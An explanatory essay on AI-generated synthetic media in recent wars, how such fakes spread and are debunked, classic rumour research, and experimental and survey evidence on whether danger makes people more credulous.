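# Synthetic media in wartime and public scepticism in a crisis

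## What synthetic media is and how it reaches people in a war

Synthetic media is video, audio or imagery generated or altered with artificial intelligence (AI). A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. Both have been part of war since at least March 2022, when hackers put a deepfake of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, on a Ukrainian broadcaster's website. In the video, he appeared to tell his troops to surrender. AI fakes have since appeared in the war in Sudan, in the fighting between India and Pakistan, and in the wars involving Israel and Iran. Some fake a leader's words, and others show battles that never happened. Because convincing fakes exist, people can also dismiss real recordings more easily.

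Wartime deception is very old. In *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023) give the example of Octavian, who used poetry and coins to spread the idea that Mark Antony was a philandering drunk. They think the new element is that nearly any party to a conflict can now produce realistic video and audio of the other side's leaders. The evidence is mixed on the common worry that people in danger are too frightened to be sceptical of such material, and some crises seem to produce too much doubt.

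### The four main products

Most current image and video generators use diffusion, which *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) describes as gradual denoising. Developers add noise to real pictures step by step and train a model to reverse the process. The trained model can then turn noise into a new picture based on the user's request. Synthetic recordings, whether made this way or with older methods, differ from one another mainly in how much of them is real.

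A face swap puts one person's face onto footage of another and keeps the pose, lighting and background of the original. The maker needs footage of a stand-in and pictures of the target. Getting enough pictures used to be the main obstacle. In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron (2019) describe a New York Times reporter who needed 1,861 images of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt to get a semi-realistic result from an early app. Four years later, Byman and colleagues described a research system at Northwestern University that worked from one good headshot and an audio recording of the target. It still needed a 15-to-20-minute video of the stand-in and several hours of training, on hardware that might cost no more than $10,000.

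Lip-synced video takes genuine footage of the target and changes mainly the mouth to match a new soundtrack. Every televised address by a head of state provides such footage. Older tools left signs that a careful viewer could catch. *Talk Like You* (2026), a paper on a newer system, lists rigid movement, blurry teeth and unstable lips among them. The newer system runs in real time and imitates how a particular person shapes their lips around a given sound, so advice to "watch the mouth" is becoming less useful.

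A cloned voice needs the least material. The maker types a script and supplies a short sample of the target speaking. A few seconds can be enough, according to Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026) in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*. Alternatively, the maker speaks the lines and voice-conversion software turns the recording into the target's voice. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) tested clones of 100 American public figures by playing listeners two recordings and asking whether the same person had made both. Listeners answered "same" 59% of the time for a clone and a real recording of its source, 69% for two real recordings of one person, and 26% for real recordings of two different people. The rate for clones was much closer to the rate for one person than to the rate for two, partly because people are poor at matching voices they hardly know. In 78% of trials, the listener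 could not pick out the first speaker's name from a short list. People might do better with a voice they know well, such as that of a president they hear every evening.

The fourth product is the fully generated scene, which needs no footage. The user types a description and receives video with sound. By the second half of 2026, Seedance, a video model from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, could generate clips of up to 30 seconds in one pass, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). Users could extend these clips to several minutes and guide the result with up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips. Such video can be cheap. Google Cloud charges $0.10 per second of output for its Gemini Omni Flash model, so a ten-second clip of an explosion costs a dollar. A later version, described in Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more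 control*, can continue an existing video from where it stops, so a user could in principle start with footage of a real street and generate what happens next.

Some companies build in safeguards. eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts* reports that Google puts an invisible watermark in every video made with Gemini Omni and has held back features that alter speech while it tests them. These safeguards apply only to people using that company's service. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone can download certain image generators and run them on their own computer, outside any company's moderation.

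The boundaries between the four products are also fading. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) presents a small addition to an existing video generator. With it, the generator can produce a scene, its soundtrack and a chosen person's voice together from a text description and a short voice sample.

Viewers often misjudge whether a video is real or AI-generated. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips. On average they judged 60% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised only 43% of the clips generated from a text description alone, and mistook more than a third of the real clips for AI. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) covers material closer to war. Three reviewers judged each of its 16,038 generated and 1,812 real videos,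 and could also answer "uncertain". They were right in 60.3% of judgments on the generated videos and 71.9% on the real ones. People in both experiments knew to look for fakes, which probably raised their scores. But they saw only the clips, whereas in real life the source or the surrounding news often reveals a fake.

### Older kinds of false footage

Deception doesn't require any of this. Cropping a photograph or erasing a banner from it takes only ordinary editing software, and putting a false caption on a genuine video or reposting footage of an old war as current takes no software at all. These methods still account for much of the falsehood in any war. Brookings, a Washington research institute, examined what circulated after the United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. It found that users were posting clips from Ukraine and from video games alongside AI-generated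 explosions in Tel Aviv, and that AI remained a small part of the disputed material on the social network X.

The difference matters for checking because a fully generated scene has no original to find. When someone recycles or edits a recording, an original exists somewhere, and finding it shows what was reused or changed. Chesney and Citron give the example of Emma González, a survivor of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. A doctored picture showed her tearing up the US Constitution, and journalists could refute it quickly because the genuine image, in which she tears up a shooting target, was already circulating widely.

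Videos that combine real footage with AI-generated elements are even harder to detect. Some Russian sources take real footage of a Ukrainian village and use AI to add a soldier with a flag. Analysts normally check such a video by matching its buildings and roads to a map, but this doesn't expose the fake because the village is real.

### From maker to audience

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group that follows the front line, traces the whole route of one of these flag videos in *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026). On 27 July 2026 Divgen, a Russian military blogger, posted a video on the messaging service Telegram that showed a Russian soldier raising a flag on the edge of Bilyi Kolodyaz, a settlement in Kharkiv Oblast. Divgen credited the 127th Motorized Rifle Regiment with taking the settlement. Another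 blogger later suggested that the unaltered footage had come from a private chat used by the unit's commander.

Viewers on both sides noticed that the soldier was impossibly large and vanished abruptly. By the next day ArmyInform, a Ukrainian military news site, had a story about a six-metre occupier. On 30 July a source covering that part of the front claimed that the general in charge had dismissed the commanders of the regiment and of its first battalion. Nobody has confirmed the dismissals. If the claim is right, the fake was made, released and exposed, and the commanders were punished, within a few days.

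How much people trust a fake depends largely on where it appears. The Zelensky video used a broadcaster's name. Divgen had the standing of a blogger with contacts at the front. An official account adds more credibility, and ISW found at least two suspected AI-altered videos on the Telegram channel of Russia's 3rd Combined Arms Army. A fake can also pose as the testimony of an ordinary person. The Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in *россияне выдумали "признание" бойца 104-й бригады ТрО* (2026) that Russian outlets spread an invented "confession" by a soldier of Ukraine's 104th Territorial Defence Brigade in November 2026. An anonymous account adds almost no credibility, but its owner risks little by posting a fake.

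Amplification is the next stage, and some of it is commercial. X pays certain users according to how often people see their posts, and Brookings counts this among the reasons sensational war footage spreads. Some amplification is organised. Brookings cites an investigation that traced a deepfake campaign to the Iranian government through identical captions and synchronised posting times. Most of the rest comes from ordinary users. Chesney and Citron describe an "information cascade", in which people stop relying on what they know themselves and pass on what others seem to have established, so the claim gains credibility with each repetition. Many people now also ask chatbots, which may not have information about the day's events.

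When a fake spreads widely enough online, the press covers it. Global media picked up the Zelensky video after it had spread on Telegram and the Russian network VKontakte. Reporting that something is fake is legitimate news, but it also shows the fake to people who would never have seen it otherwise.

Debunking means correcting a false claim after it has spread. It can be quick. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video From 'SUETA' Shows Damage To Kerch Strait Bridge* (2026) appeared on 16 November, the same day as the drone attack supposedly shown in the AI-generated video. But even a quick correction may not reach the people who saw the false claim. Chesney and Citron cite research in which Facebook users who had read false news almost never went on to read a fact-check of it. Pre-bunking tries to avoid this problem by warning people about a false claim, or a method of deception, before they encounter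 it.

Provenance data is information attached to a file that records the file's origin and edits. The main technical standard, C2PA, ties that record to the file with a cryptographic signature. Wu and colleagues point out that a screen capture or a platform's re-encoding can strip the record out. Even an intact record cannot establish that the event shown in the file took place, because it documents only how the file was made.

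### What the makers want

Byman and colleagues drew up an early list of possible wartime uses of synthetic media, most of which have precedents from before AI. One is to falsify orders, as in the Zelensky video; a fake commander might also tell a well-defended unit to retreat. Another is to demoralise troops, for instance with footage of generals laughing at the dead or calling the war lost. A third is to divide allies. During the Cold War the KGB "leaked" forged American reports that called for using nuclear weapons on the territory of NATO members, and a video of a leader sneering at an ally's casualties could have a similar effect. The list also includes discrediting leaders, polarising societies and inventing a pretext for war.

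Claiming success has turned out to be more important than that list suggested. Byman and colleagues imagined a deepfake of enemy soldiers raising a flag in a captured city, but as a way to make the defenders flee. The Russian flag videos seem to be meant for other audiences. ISW thinks some units may use them to persuade their superiors that they have met a deadline, while the broader campaign aims to convince Western governments that Russia's victory is inevitable. A second case also suggests that some fakes are meant for superiors. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026) covers a regiment near Dobropillia whose commander had reportedly presented altered videos as evidence of advances. Brookings argues that Iran, as the weaker side militarily, gained in 2026 from exaggerating the damage it had done and wearing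 down American support for the war.

The last aim, discrediting evidence, does not require a fake. Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage someone gains by calling a real recording fake. The claim is plausible because convincing fakes exist. An army filmed committing a crime, for example, can say that AI made the video.

### Seeing, believing, sharing and acting

A view count shows only that a video played on people's screens, but reports on wartime fakes often give that number and leave readers to infer the damage. *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, covers 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items that people in the UK saw tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. Full Fact judged that 66 of them (58.9%) had no or very limited potential for consequences. It assessed potential harm in a chosen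 sample, mostly outside war, and did not measure what viewers went on to do. The finding is still a good reason not to assume that a widely seen fake has a large effect.

Belief is hard to measure because a viewer can be wrong about whether a file is authentic but right about whether the claim attached to it is true, or the reverse. Someone may take a generated explosion for real footage and still doubt that it happened in Tel Aviv. At a pro-government rally in Tehran in April 2026, a photographer photographed a woman holding up an AI-generated picture of Iran's new Supreme Leader in military uniform, and she may well have known it was AI-generated. Experiments in which participants judge whether media is real or AI-generated don't measure whether they believe the claim attached to it.

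People also share things they do not believe, to mock them or to ask whether they are true, and some of those who shared the six-metre soldier were presumably mocking him. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) treats judging a video and intending to share it as separate questions, and links intending to share with overconfidence in one's ability to spot AI video. Its 42 test videos were about health, the environment and entertainment, so the result may not hold for someone under bombardment. It also relies on intentions stated in a survey, which may differ from what people actually share.

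Whether synthetic media leads people to act matters most to an army or a government, but there is less evidence about this than about its other effects. People's actions do not always depend on believing a fake. The Russian general who reportedly dismissed two commanders did so because a fake had failed. In Gabon, the president gave a stiff, expressionless video address, after which critics questioned his fitness to rule and soldiers attempted a coup. It was never clear whether the address was a deepfake or the president was ill. Byman and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty may have been enough to prompt action, with each group drawing its own conclusion about him.

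## How rumours form when official information is missing

When people cannot learn from an official source what is happening, they try to work it out among themselves. Rumours are the unverified claims they pass on as they do so. In the week after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, some people said that the Allies had destroyed the city with a fine mist of gasoline, and others that the bomb had released energy by splitting small particles. DiFonzo and Bordia (2007), in *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, count both explanations as rumours because they define a rumour by its weak evidence, regardless of whether the claim is true.

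Much of the research on rumour comes from the Second World War, but it still helps to explain why the same AI-faked video might cause panic one week and ridicule the next.

### Importance times ambiguity

The best-known theory is by two American psychologists, Gordon Allport and Leo Postman. In a 1945 paper, which appears in Schramm's *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1954), they proposed that rumours about a subject circulate in proportion to its importance and its ambiguity in the lives of a group's members. Their 1947 book turned this into a formula:

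R ~ i × a

Here R is the amount of rumour, i is the importance of the subject to the people concerned, and a is the ambiguity of the evidence about it. Importance and ambiguity were both high after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, because the attack affected nearly every American and nobody seemed certain how bad the losses were. Evidence can be ambiguous because people have no news, because they have several conflicting reports of equal credibility, or because they distrust the official account. Allport and Postman attributed the Pearl Harbor rumours to distrust, because many Americans doubted that the government was being candid.

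Because importance and ambiguity are multiplied, no rumour forms if either is zero. People do not spread rumours about things they don't care about, however unclear the facts are, or about vital matters when everyone already has the facts.

Suppose a video appears in which a head of state orders his army to surrender. Importance and ambiguity are each scored from 0 to 1, using invented numbers. For soldiers and for families in a city under attack, importance is close to 1 whatever the leader does. If nobody has seen or heard from him for a day, they have little to check the video against. He might have fled, been captured or made a deal. If ambiguity is 0.9, multiplying it by importance gives about 0.9.

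Now suppose that he appears live every evening, talks about that day's events, and is due to speak again in three hours. The order would matter just as much if it were real, but ambiguity might be 0.2, so the product falls to 0.2 and less than a quarter of the rumour remains. Adding the terms instead of multiplying them would give 1.9 in the first case and 1.2 in the second, a much smaller drop. So if the terms do multiply, a government can suppress most of the rumour by making the facts clear, even though it can't make a surrender less important.

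The regular schedule is probably much of the reason this works, because people know when they will find out whether the order is real and lose little by waiting. But if the leader misses an evening, his absence itself becomes a reason for suspicion. His appearances also help only if people accept them as genuine, and they may not. When a rumour spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died, people dismissed real recordings of him as fakes.

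Allport and Postman obtained, almost by accident, a rough measure of how a leader's speech can affect belief in a rumour. On 20 February 1942, they asked about 200 college students whether the losses at Pearl Harbor were greater than the official report had stated, and 68% thought they were. Three days later, President Roosevelt devoted a broadcast to denying the rumours. On 25 February, the researchers put the same question to a comparable group. About two thirds of the students who had missed the speech thought the losses were greater, compared with about 44% of those who had heard or read it.

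Other news in those five days probably doesn't explain the difference, since opinion barely changed among students who had missed the speech. But the students who followed it may already have trusted Roosevelt more, so its true effect could be smaller. Even if the speech caused the whole difference, more than two in five of the students who followed it remained unconvinced.

### What the formula leaves out

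Allport and Postman adapted their formula from the psychologist Douglas McGregor's work on what influences people's predictions. They had no data on rumours showing that the two terms multiply. The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani, in the encyclopedia entry *Rumor*, accepts that they had identified the important variables but notes that nobody had demonstrated the exact relationship.

There is reasonable evidence that each variable matters. Shibutani describes a study of a housing project where a rumour spread that a community worker trying to set up a nursery school was a communist. Of the residents with children aged one to five, 62% had heard it, compared with 28% of the others. Parents of small children had more at stake, but they may also have talked to one another more.

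An experiment in a girls' school gives stronger evidence. In *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, Schachter and Burdick (1955) planted a rumour that someone had stolen examination papers, then arranged for some pupils to see a girl called out of class without explanation. Pupils who saw this spread the rumour at nearly twice the rate of those who did not, according to *Rumors during organizational change* (Bordia and DiFonzo, 2013). Where confusion was widespread, pupils who considered the matter important also passed on the rumour far more and came up with far more new ones. These results fit the formula, but they would also fit a version that added the terms instead of multiplying them. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to show that importance makes little or no difference once people know the facts.

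The psychologist Ralph Rosnow later revised the theory by adding anxiety and credulity, meaning how readily people believe the rumour. Anxiety differs from ambiguity, since someone can know what is happening and be terrified by it. Credulity matters more for synthetic media. In the original formula, a crude surrender video and a flawless one produce the same amount of rumour if importance and ambiguity are equal. In Rosnow's account, the flawless one should spread further because people are more inclined to pass on what they believe.

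Bordia and DiFonzo tested part of this in a company division that was cutting its staff by half. They surveyed employees twice before the layoffs were announced and twice after. In every survey, anxious and uncertain employees had passed on a larger share of the rumours they had heard. Rumours did not seem to calm people, since those who had heard more of them in the first survey were more anxious and uncertain in the second.

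Employees who trusted the management spread rumours mainly when they were anxious or uncertain, while those who distrusted it spread them regardless. The survey cannot establish causation, and findings from a factory may not apply in a war. But if the same holds for citizens and governments, releasing more information will help a distrusted government less than a trusted one.

Some rumours have little to do with missing facts. In 1944 the psychologist Robert Knapp published a classification of wartime rumours, based on 1,000 that researchers had collected across the United States in 1942. Allport and Postman give the breakdown:

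| Type of rumour | Share |
|---|---|
| Hostility ("wedge-driving"), against an ally, an institution or a minority | 66% |
| Fear ("bogey") | 25% |
| Wish ("pipe-dream") | 2% |
| Unclassifiable | 7% |

The hostile rumours included claims that the Army was wasting whole sides of beef and that the Russians were greasing their guns with American butter. Each rumour counts once in these figures, however many people heard it. The mix changed as the war went on, and just before victory almost all the rumours were about the end of the fighting.

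Hostility was also the most common theme in a larger American collection of 4,500 rumours gathered over eleven months. The Office of War Information's *Rumours in Wartime* (1943) reports that factual denials did little to stop the hostile ones. When officials exposed one, another expressing the same hatred took its place. The formula therefore suits a false surrender order, where people want to establish a fact, better than it suits a story that some minority is dodging the draft.

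### When rumours become more accurate

Allport and Postman thought that nobody should ever rely on a rumour. They based this on a laboratory version of the children's game of telephone. One person heard a description of a picture, containing about twenty details, and repeated it to the next person in a chain of six or seven. About 70% of the details disappeared within five or six retellings. The remaining details became more prominent and shifted towards what people expected to hear. One picture showed a white man holding a razor while arguing with a Black man, and in more than half of the experiments the retellings moved the razor to the Black man's hand.

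But the listeners in these experiments could not ask questions, and nothing depended on whether they got the story right. Allport and Postman acknowledged both points but argued that real rumours would mostly be worse, because fear and hatred would distort them further.

The Indian psychologist Jamuna Prasad took a more social view of rumour than Allport and Postman later did. He studied the rumours that followed the great Indian earthquake of 1934 and suggested that an unexplained change leaves people with a nagging feeling that something is missing, so they supply an explanation. According to *Experiencing the Extraordinary and the Ordinary*, a historical study, he returned to the subject in 1950 with material from further earthquakes, partly in reaction to Allport and Postman's treatment of rumour as an individual experience.

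The 1934 rumours also showed that people can act on a claim they do not believe, as Nicholas DiFonzo notes in the encyclopedia entry *Rumors*. If someone says another shock is coming, sleeping outdoors is little trouble and could save your life. A soldier who doubts a surrender order might likewise stop advancing until he hears more.

Shibutani treated rumour as a form of group problem-solving. People deprived of reliable news pool what they know, discard details that do not fit, and settle on the most plausible account, which can still be badly wrong. For example, German soldiers who invaded Belgium in 1914 had expected no resistance, and the Belgian army's guerrilla tactics shocked them. They reasoned from what they knew of the French irregulars who fought the Germans in 1870, and concluded that priests were inciting civilians to murder and that there were machine guns in the church towers.

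The best evidence that groups can find the truth through rumour comes from the sociologist Theodore Caplow's study of American soldiers in the South Pacific during the Second World War, which found that many rumours became more accurate as they spread. Shibutani's summary of the study gives several reasons. The soldiers were in danger and tried to check what they heard. They dropped details that officials denied. Rumours also travelled along a few established paths, so people learned who was unreliable and stopped listening to them. DiFonzo adds that soldiers in one wartime field study could ask a superior officer whether a rumour was false.

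These conditions often do not hold in an emergency. DiFonzo finds that rumours in established workplace networks tend to be accurate, while those after natural disasters tend to be false. Shibutani thought that people evaluate reports carefully when excitement is mild, but in a catastrophe accept what suits the prevailing mood. Caplow's soldiers do not fit this view well, since they stayed critical while in danger. Experiments on fear and belief test the question more directly. I think the chance to check reports probably matters at least as much as emotion.

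A military unit in contact with its headquarters is in a similar position to the soldiers Caplow studied, but a civilian reading an anonymous Telegram channel during a blackout has no officer to ask and does not know how often the channel has been wrong.

People online at least try to check rumours. In *Problem Solving in Social Interactions on the Internet* (2004), Bordia and DiFonzo followed fourteen rumours through internet discussion groups and classified the statements people made about them. Participants asked for information, supplied it, weighed it, and said whether they believed the rumour. The study shows that they reasoned together, but not how often they reached the right answer. *Rumors Have Rules*, a more recent article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, offers a framework for judging online rumours. It keeps importance and ambiguity as factors and adds trust in official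 information, the claim's novelty and emotional tone, and the position in a social network from which it spreads.

### The gap between demand and supply

In Shibutani's account, rumours form when demand for news exceeds the supply from authoritative channels. Censorship or a destroyed telephone exchange can cause such a shortage. In an attack, demand rises within minutes, while officials may need hours to establish what happened.

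Between receiving a warning and acting on it, people often look for confirmation from other people and sources, which is called milling. In 1955, a week after severe floods, many people fled Port Jervis, New York, because of a rumour that a dam was about to break. Researchers found that some residents shouted warnings to anyone within range, but most turned first to friends and relatives. Shibutani notes that many people in disasters wait until the last possible moment to act. Milling gives an army or a government time to expose a false surrender order, but it also delays people who have received a genuine order to evacuate.

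The usual advice to officials in a crisis is to speak early, separate what they know from what they do not, and tell people when they will hear more. The case for speaking early is that people believe a rumour more the more often they hear it, so Bordia and DiFonzo expect it to become harder to counter with time. In an experiment that DiFonzo describes, participants who heard negative rumours about a food manufacturer and then read a "no comment" from the company were as uncertain and suspicious as those who heard only the rumours.

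Officials who speak early can also be wrong. After Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, the news media reported killings and rapes as fact on the word of the mayor and the police chief. DiFonzo and Bordia note that these statements turned out to be unsubstantiated. If the two men had said they were passing on unconfirmed reports, they would have risked less credibility, and journalists would have had a reason to check.

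An official who does not yet have the facts can still explain how he will get them. In a survey DiFonzo cites, experienced public relations officers gave some of their highest ratings to explaining how an organisation will make its decisions and to confirming true rumours. In the surrender example, a defence ministry could say within minutes that it is trying to reach the president, that he will speak at eight o'clock, and that units should follow their existing orders until then.

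Researchers disagree about how well denials work. Shibutani thought that they usually fail, because a rumour does not develop unless people find it plausible. DiFonzo, drawing on later experiments, considers them effective overall, especially when people see the source as honest and well informed, and when the denial includes something they can do to protect themselves. Those experiments dealt with matters such as admission to a psychology course, where participants had less reason to be afraid than people in a crisis. The Pearl Harbor survey falls between the two positions, since the denial seems to have persuaded a substantial minority of the doubters.

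In wartime, officials have to keep some facts secret, including facts that many people can see for themselves. The Office of War Information gave the example of a warship in an American harbour, which newspapers could not mention even though much of the town could see it. A leader who appears live at a fixed time every evening may also help an enemy find him.

Officials trying to counter rumours must also decide whether to blame the enemy. Shibutani thought the only method that seemed to work was convincing people that the enemy had a powerful propaganda machine, so that they would attribute any inconvenient report to it. The Office of War Information warned against overdoing this, because people might come to think the enemy's propaganda unbeatable. It had also found relatively little connection between the rumours it collected and enemy propaganda. Knapp told The Harvard Crimson, in *Faculty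 Members Edit Rumor Clinic*, that the Axis had probably inspired only a small percentage of the rumours. People who discount every inconvenient report as enemy propaganda will also discount the true ones.

### What a video adds to a rumour

Spoken rumours are hard to plant because they change as people repeat them. Shibutani points out that a propagandist can leak a story into a community, but its members then reshape it into whatever they find plausible. A video file stays largely the same as it spreads. If it shows a leader giving an order, the ten-thousandth viewer hears the same words as the first. People can still change the caption or cut the clip down to its most striking seconds, but the maker keeps much more control over the content than someone who starts a spoken rumour.

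A video also seems to provide the evidence that a rumour lacks. Someone told that the president has surrendered can ask how the speaker knows, but after watching the president say it, he may feel like a witness and see no need to ask. Milling then becomes less useful, because friends may answer a request for confirmation by sending the same clip. Copies from five people can feel like separate confirmations, though they all come from one file. The check that Caplow observed may also weaken, since a person risks less of his reputation by forwarding a video than by vouching for a story.

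The formula is limited because it measures how much rumour circulates, not how much harm it does. If every soldier believed a fake surrender video, they would have little to speculate about, yet the video would do the most harm. Rumour would grow once some began to doubt it.

A video's content stays the same as people share it, which also helps those checking it. People may drop an implausible detail when they retell a spoken rumour, but everyone who opened the Russian flag video saw the same six-metre soldier.

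## Whether danger makes people easier to deceive

Some experiments partly support the common assumption that frightened people will believe almost anything, but surveys in war zones have sometimes found that the people closest to the fighting were the hardest to mislead. These results conflict partly because "easier to deceive" covers two different changes. A frightened person may become worse at telling true reports from false ones, or may just become more willing to believe reports of every kind.

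### Believing more and judging worse

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates these changes. Suppose a researcher shows people a mixture of true and false reports and asks which ones they believe. H is the share of true reports they accept, and F is the share of false reports they accept. From these the researcher calculates discernment (d′) and response bias (c):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

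c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The theory assumes that each report seems credible to a person to some degree. True reports tend to seem more credible than false ones, but the two groups overlap, and the person accepts any report above some threshold of credibility. Discernment is the distance between the averages of the two groups. If it is zero, people accept false reports as often as true ones. Response bias measures where people set the threshold, and is positive if they lean towards doubt and negative if they lean towards belief.

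The figures in this table are invented.

| Situation | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Crisis in which people believe more | 80% | 53% | 0.77 | −0.46 |
| Crisis in which people judge worse | 60% | 53% | 0.18 | −0.16 |
| Crisis in which people doubt more | 40% | 15% | 0.78 | 0.64 |

In calm conditions, z(H) is 0.253 and z(F) is −0.524, which gives a discernment of about 0.78. When a crisis makes people believe more, the values become 0.842 and 0.075, and discernment barely changes, at about 0.77. Belief in fakes rises from 30% to 53%, but people now also believe 80% of the true reports, including true warnings. A researcher who counted only the fakes might wrongly conclude that people had become worse at telling true reports from fakes. In the third row, people believe just as many fakes but no more of the true reports than in calm conditions.

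The last row shows the opposite problem. People believe half as many fakes as in calm conditions, but they also reject most of what is true and are no better at telling real from fake.

If danger has made people readier to believe what they see, a general appeal to be suspicious might reverse that, but it could also lead them to ignore an air-raid warning. The appeal would do little for people who can't tell real material from fake, who need better information or more time.

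Leaning towards belief can also be sensible when the report is a warning. *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs* (Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete, 2014) compares this to a smoke detector. A false alarm over burnt toast does much less harm than a missed fire, so designers deliberately make the detector too sensitive.

A precaution is worth taking if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × K, where p is the probability that the warning is true, L is the loss from ignoring a true warning, and K is the loss from taking a needless precaution. This is the same as saying that p is greater than K ÷ (K + L). If ignoring a real missile would be 99 times as bad as wasting an hour in a basement, people should take shelter whenever they think there is more than a 1% chance that the warning is true. Soldiers who obey a false surrender order may lose their freedom and the town they were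 defending, so a soldier can reasonably require stronger evidence to surrender than to take shelter.

### Threat, emotion and haste

Fessler and colleagues tested whether people believe warnings more readily than claims about benefits. They wrote two versions of each of ten facts, one giving the percentage of people who come to harm from some activity and the other giving the percentage who enjoy its benefits unharmed. Volunteers recruited through Craigslist in American cities saw one version of each fact, presented as an extract from the news, and rated how likely it was to be true on a scale from 1 to 7.

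The 202 participants in the first study rated the hazard versions 4.74 on average and the benefit versions 4.34. The gap was 0.55 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider medium-sized. A second study with 977 people found almost the same gap, 0.58. Since the two versions stated the same fact, the difference was response bias, and the design could not show whether people were any worse at telling true claims from false ones.

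It also provides little evidence about the effect of being in danger. In the second study, people who saw the world as more dangerous believed the hazard versions more, but the link was very weak (a standardised coefficient of 0.08, where 1 is a perfect match). Causation could also run the other way, since people who readily believe warnings may come to see the world as dangerous.

Some evidence suggests that emotion harms discernment itself, the ability to tell true news from false. Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, asked 409 Americans how strongly they felt each of 20 emotions, then had them judge 20 political headlines, half of them false. People who felt more scared believed the false headlines more but not the true ones. The same was true of people who felt more excited, proud or ashamed, so the pattern was not specific to fear.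 The exceptions were feeling interested, alert, determined or attentive, which were not linked to worse discernment. People under attack may well feel both alert and scared.

To test cause and effect, Martel and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,884 people. They told some participants to rely on emotion and others to rely on reason, and in three of the experiments a control group got neither instruction. On a scale from 1 to 6, average belief in false headlines was 2.20 in the control group and 2.32 among those relying on emotion, an increase of about 10% when measured from the bottom of the scale. Belief in true headlines did not change significantly, so the gap between belief in true and false headlines shrank from about 1.31 points to 1.21.

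This effect is small and not well established. The overall test of whether the instructions changed discernment narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.069). Three of the experiments used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and showed a clearer effect, while the fourth, with 1,175 people from another survey company, showed essentially none. Its participants followed the instructions less closely, which might explain the result. Being told to use your feelings is also very different from experiencing real danger, such as hearing an explosion.

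The clearest experimental evidence concerns haste. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) gave people seven seconds to judge whether a headline was accurate while remembering a pattern of five dots on a grid. Participants then saw the same headline again and could take as long as they liked. The experiment and its preliminary test involved 1,635 people, some of whom answered only once and without any pressure.

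Participants believed false headlines more in their hurried answers than in their considered ones. The researchers estimated that the odds of someone calling a false political headline accurate fell by roughly a third on the second look, while answers about true headlines hardly changed. This held whether or not the headline suited the person's politics. Haste therefore made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones, not just more inclined to believe headlines in general.

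If this carries over to war, a fake that calls for instant action should deceive more people than one that leaves them time to think. Milling, the search for confirmation before acting, would protect people partly because it gives them that time. But the participants in these experiments were not in danger and gained nothing by answering correctly. They could not go and look for themselves or phone a relative in the next town. They also judged short texts, and people may judge a video of a president speaking differently.

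### People close to the fighting

In the *Introduction* to *Seeing Is Disbelieving*, the political scientist Daniel Silverman (2024) argues that war gives some civilians both the means and the motive to see through lies. He starts from the observation that people usually interpret distant events to fit what they already think of the two sides. They can do so because being wrong does them little harm. Someone whose street is under bombardment needs to know who is being hit and why, even if he detests the country doing the bombing, because a comforting error about its targets could kill him. He can also compare television reports with what he and his neighbours have seen.

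Silverman's main test comes from Iraq, where an American-led coalition was bombing the Islamic State (ISIL). According to a rumour, the planes were really attacking the Popular Mobilization Forces, Shia-led militias that were nominally on the coalition's side. Airwars, an organisation that tracks air campaigns, found only a few dozen credible reports of friendly fire among more than 10,000 strikes in Iraq.

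In 2016 an Iraqi polling company asked 3,500 people across the country whether they agreed that the air strikes mainly targeted the militias, and whether they agreed that the strikes mainly helped ISIL. Both claims were false but widely believed. On a scale from 0 to 4, average agreement was 2.05 for the first claim and 1.96 for the second. *Proximity to the Fighting and the Puncturing of Factual Bias in Iraq* (2024), Silverman's chapter on the survey, reports that people who had lived under ISIL, where most of the bombs fell, were less likely to believe either claim. So were people who lived nearer to recorded strikes.

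In the book's *Appendix*, each step up a scale of time spent under ISIL went with a drop of 0.12 points in belief that the strikes targeted the militias and 0.13 points in belief that they helped ISIL. These estimates control for sect, trust in the United States, television habits and attitudes to ISIL, among other things. The gap between Shia and Sunni Arabs was as large as four or five such steps. People's experience therefore mattered, but so did their existing views and the television they watched. Regular viewers of al-Iraqiyya, the state channel, were more likely to believe that the strikes targeted the militias, and regular viewers of the private channel al-Sharqiyya were less likely to.

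Silverman checked whether people who had lived longer under ISIL simply felt differently about the militias. He found no significant link between time under ISIL and fears that the militias would punish or displace people. But both statements in his survey were false, so in signal detection terms the answers measure how often people believed false claims (F), not how often they believed true ones (H). People near the bombing may have known the truth, or they may have become suspicious of every claim. Only a true statement in the same survey, compared across the same groups, could separate the two explanations.

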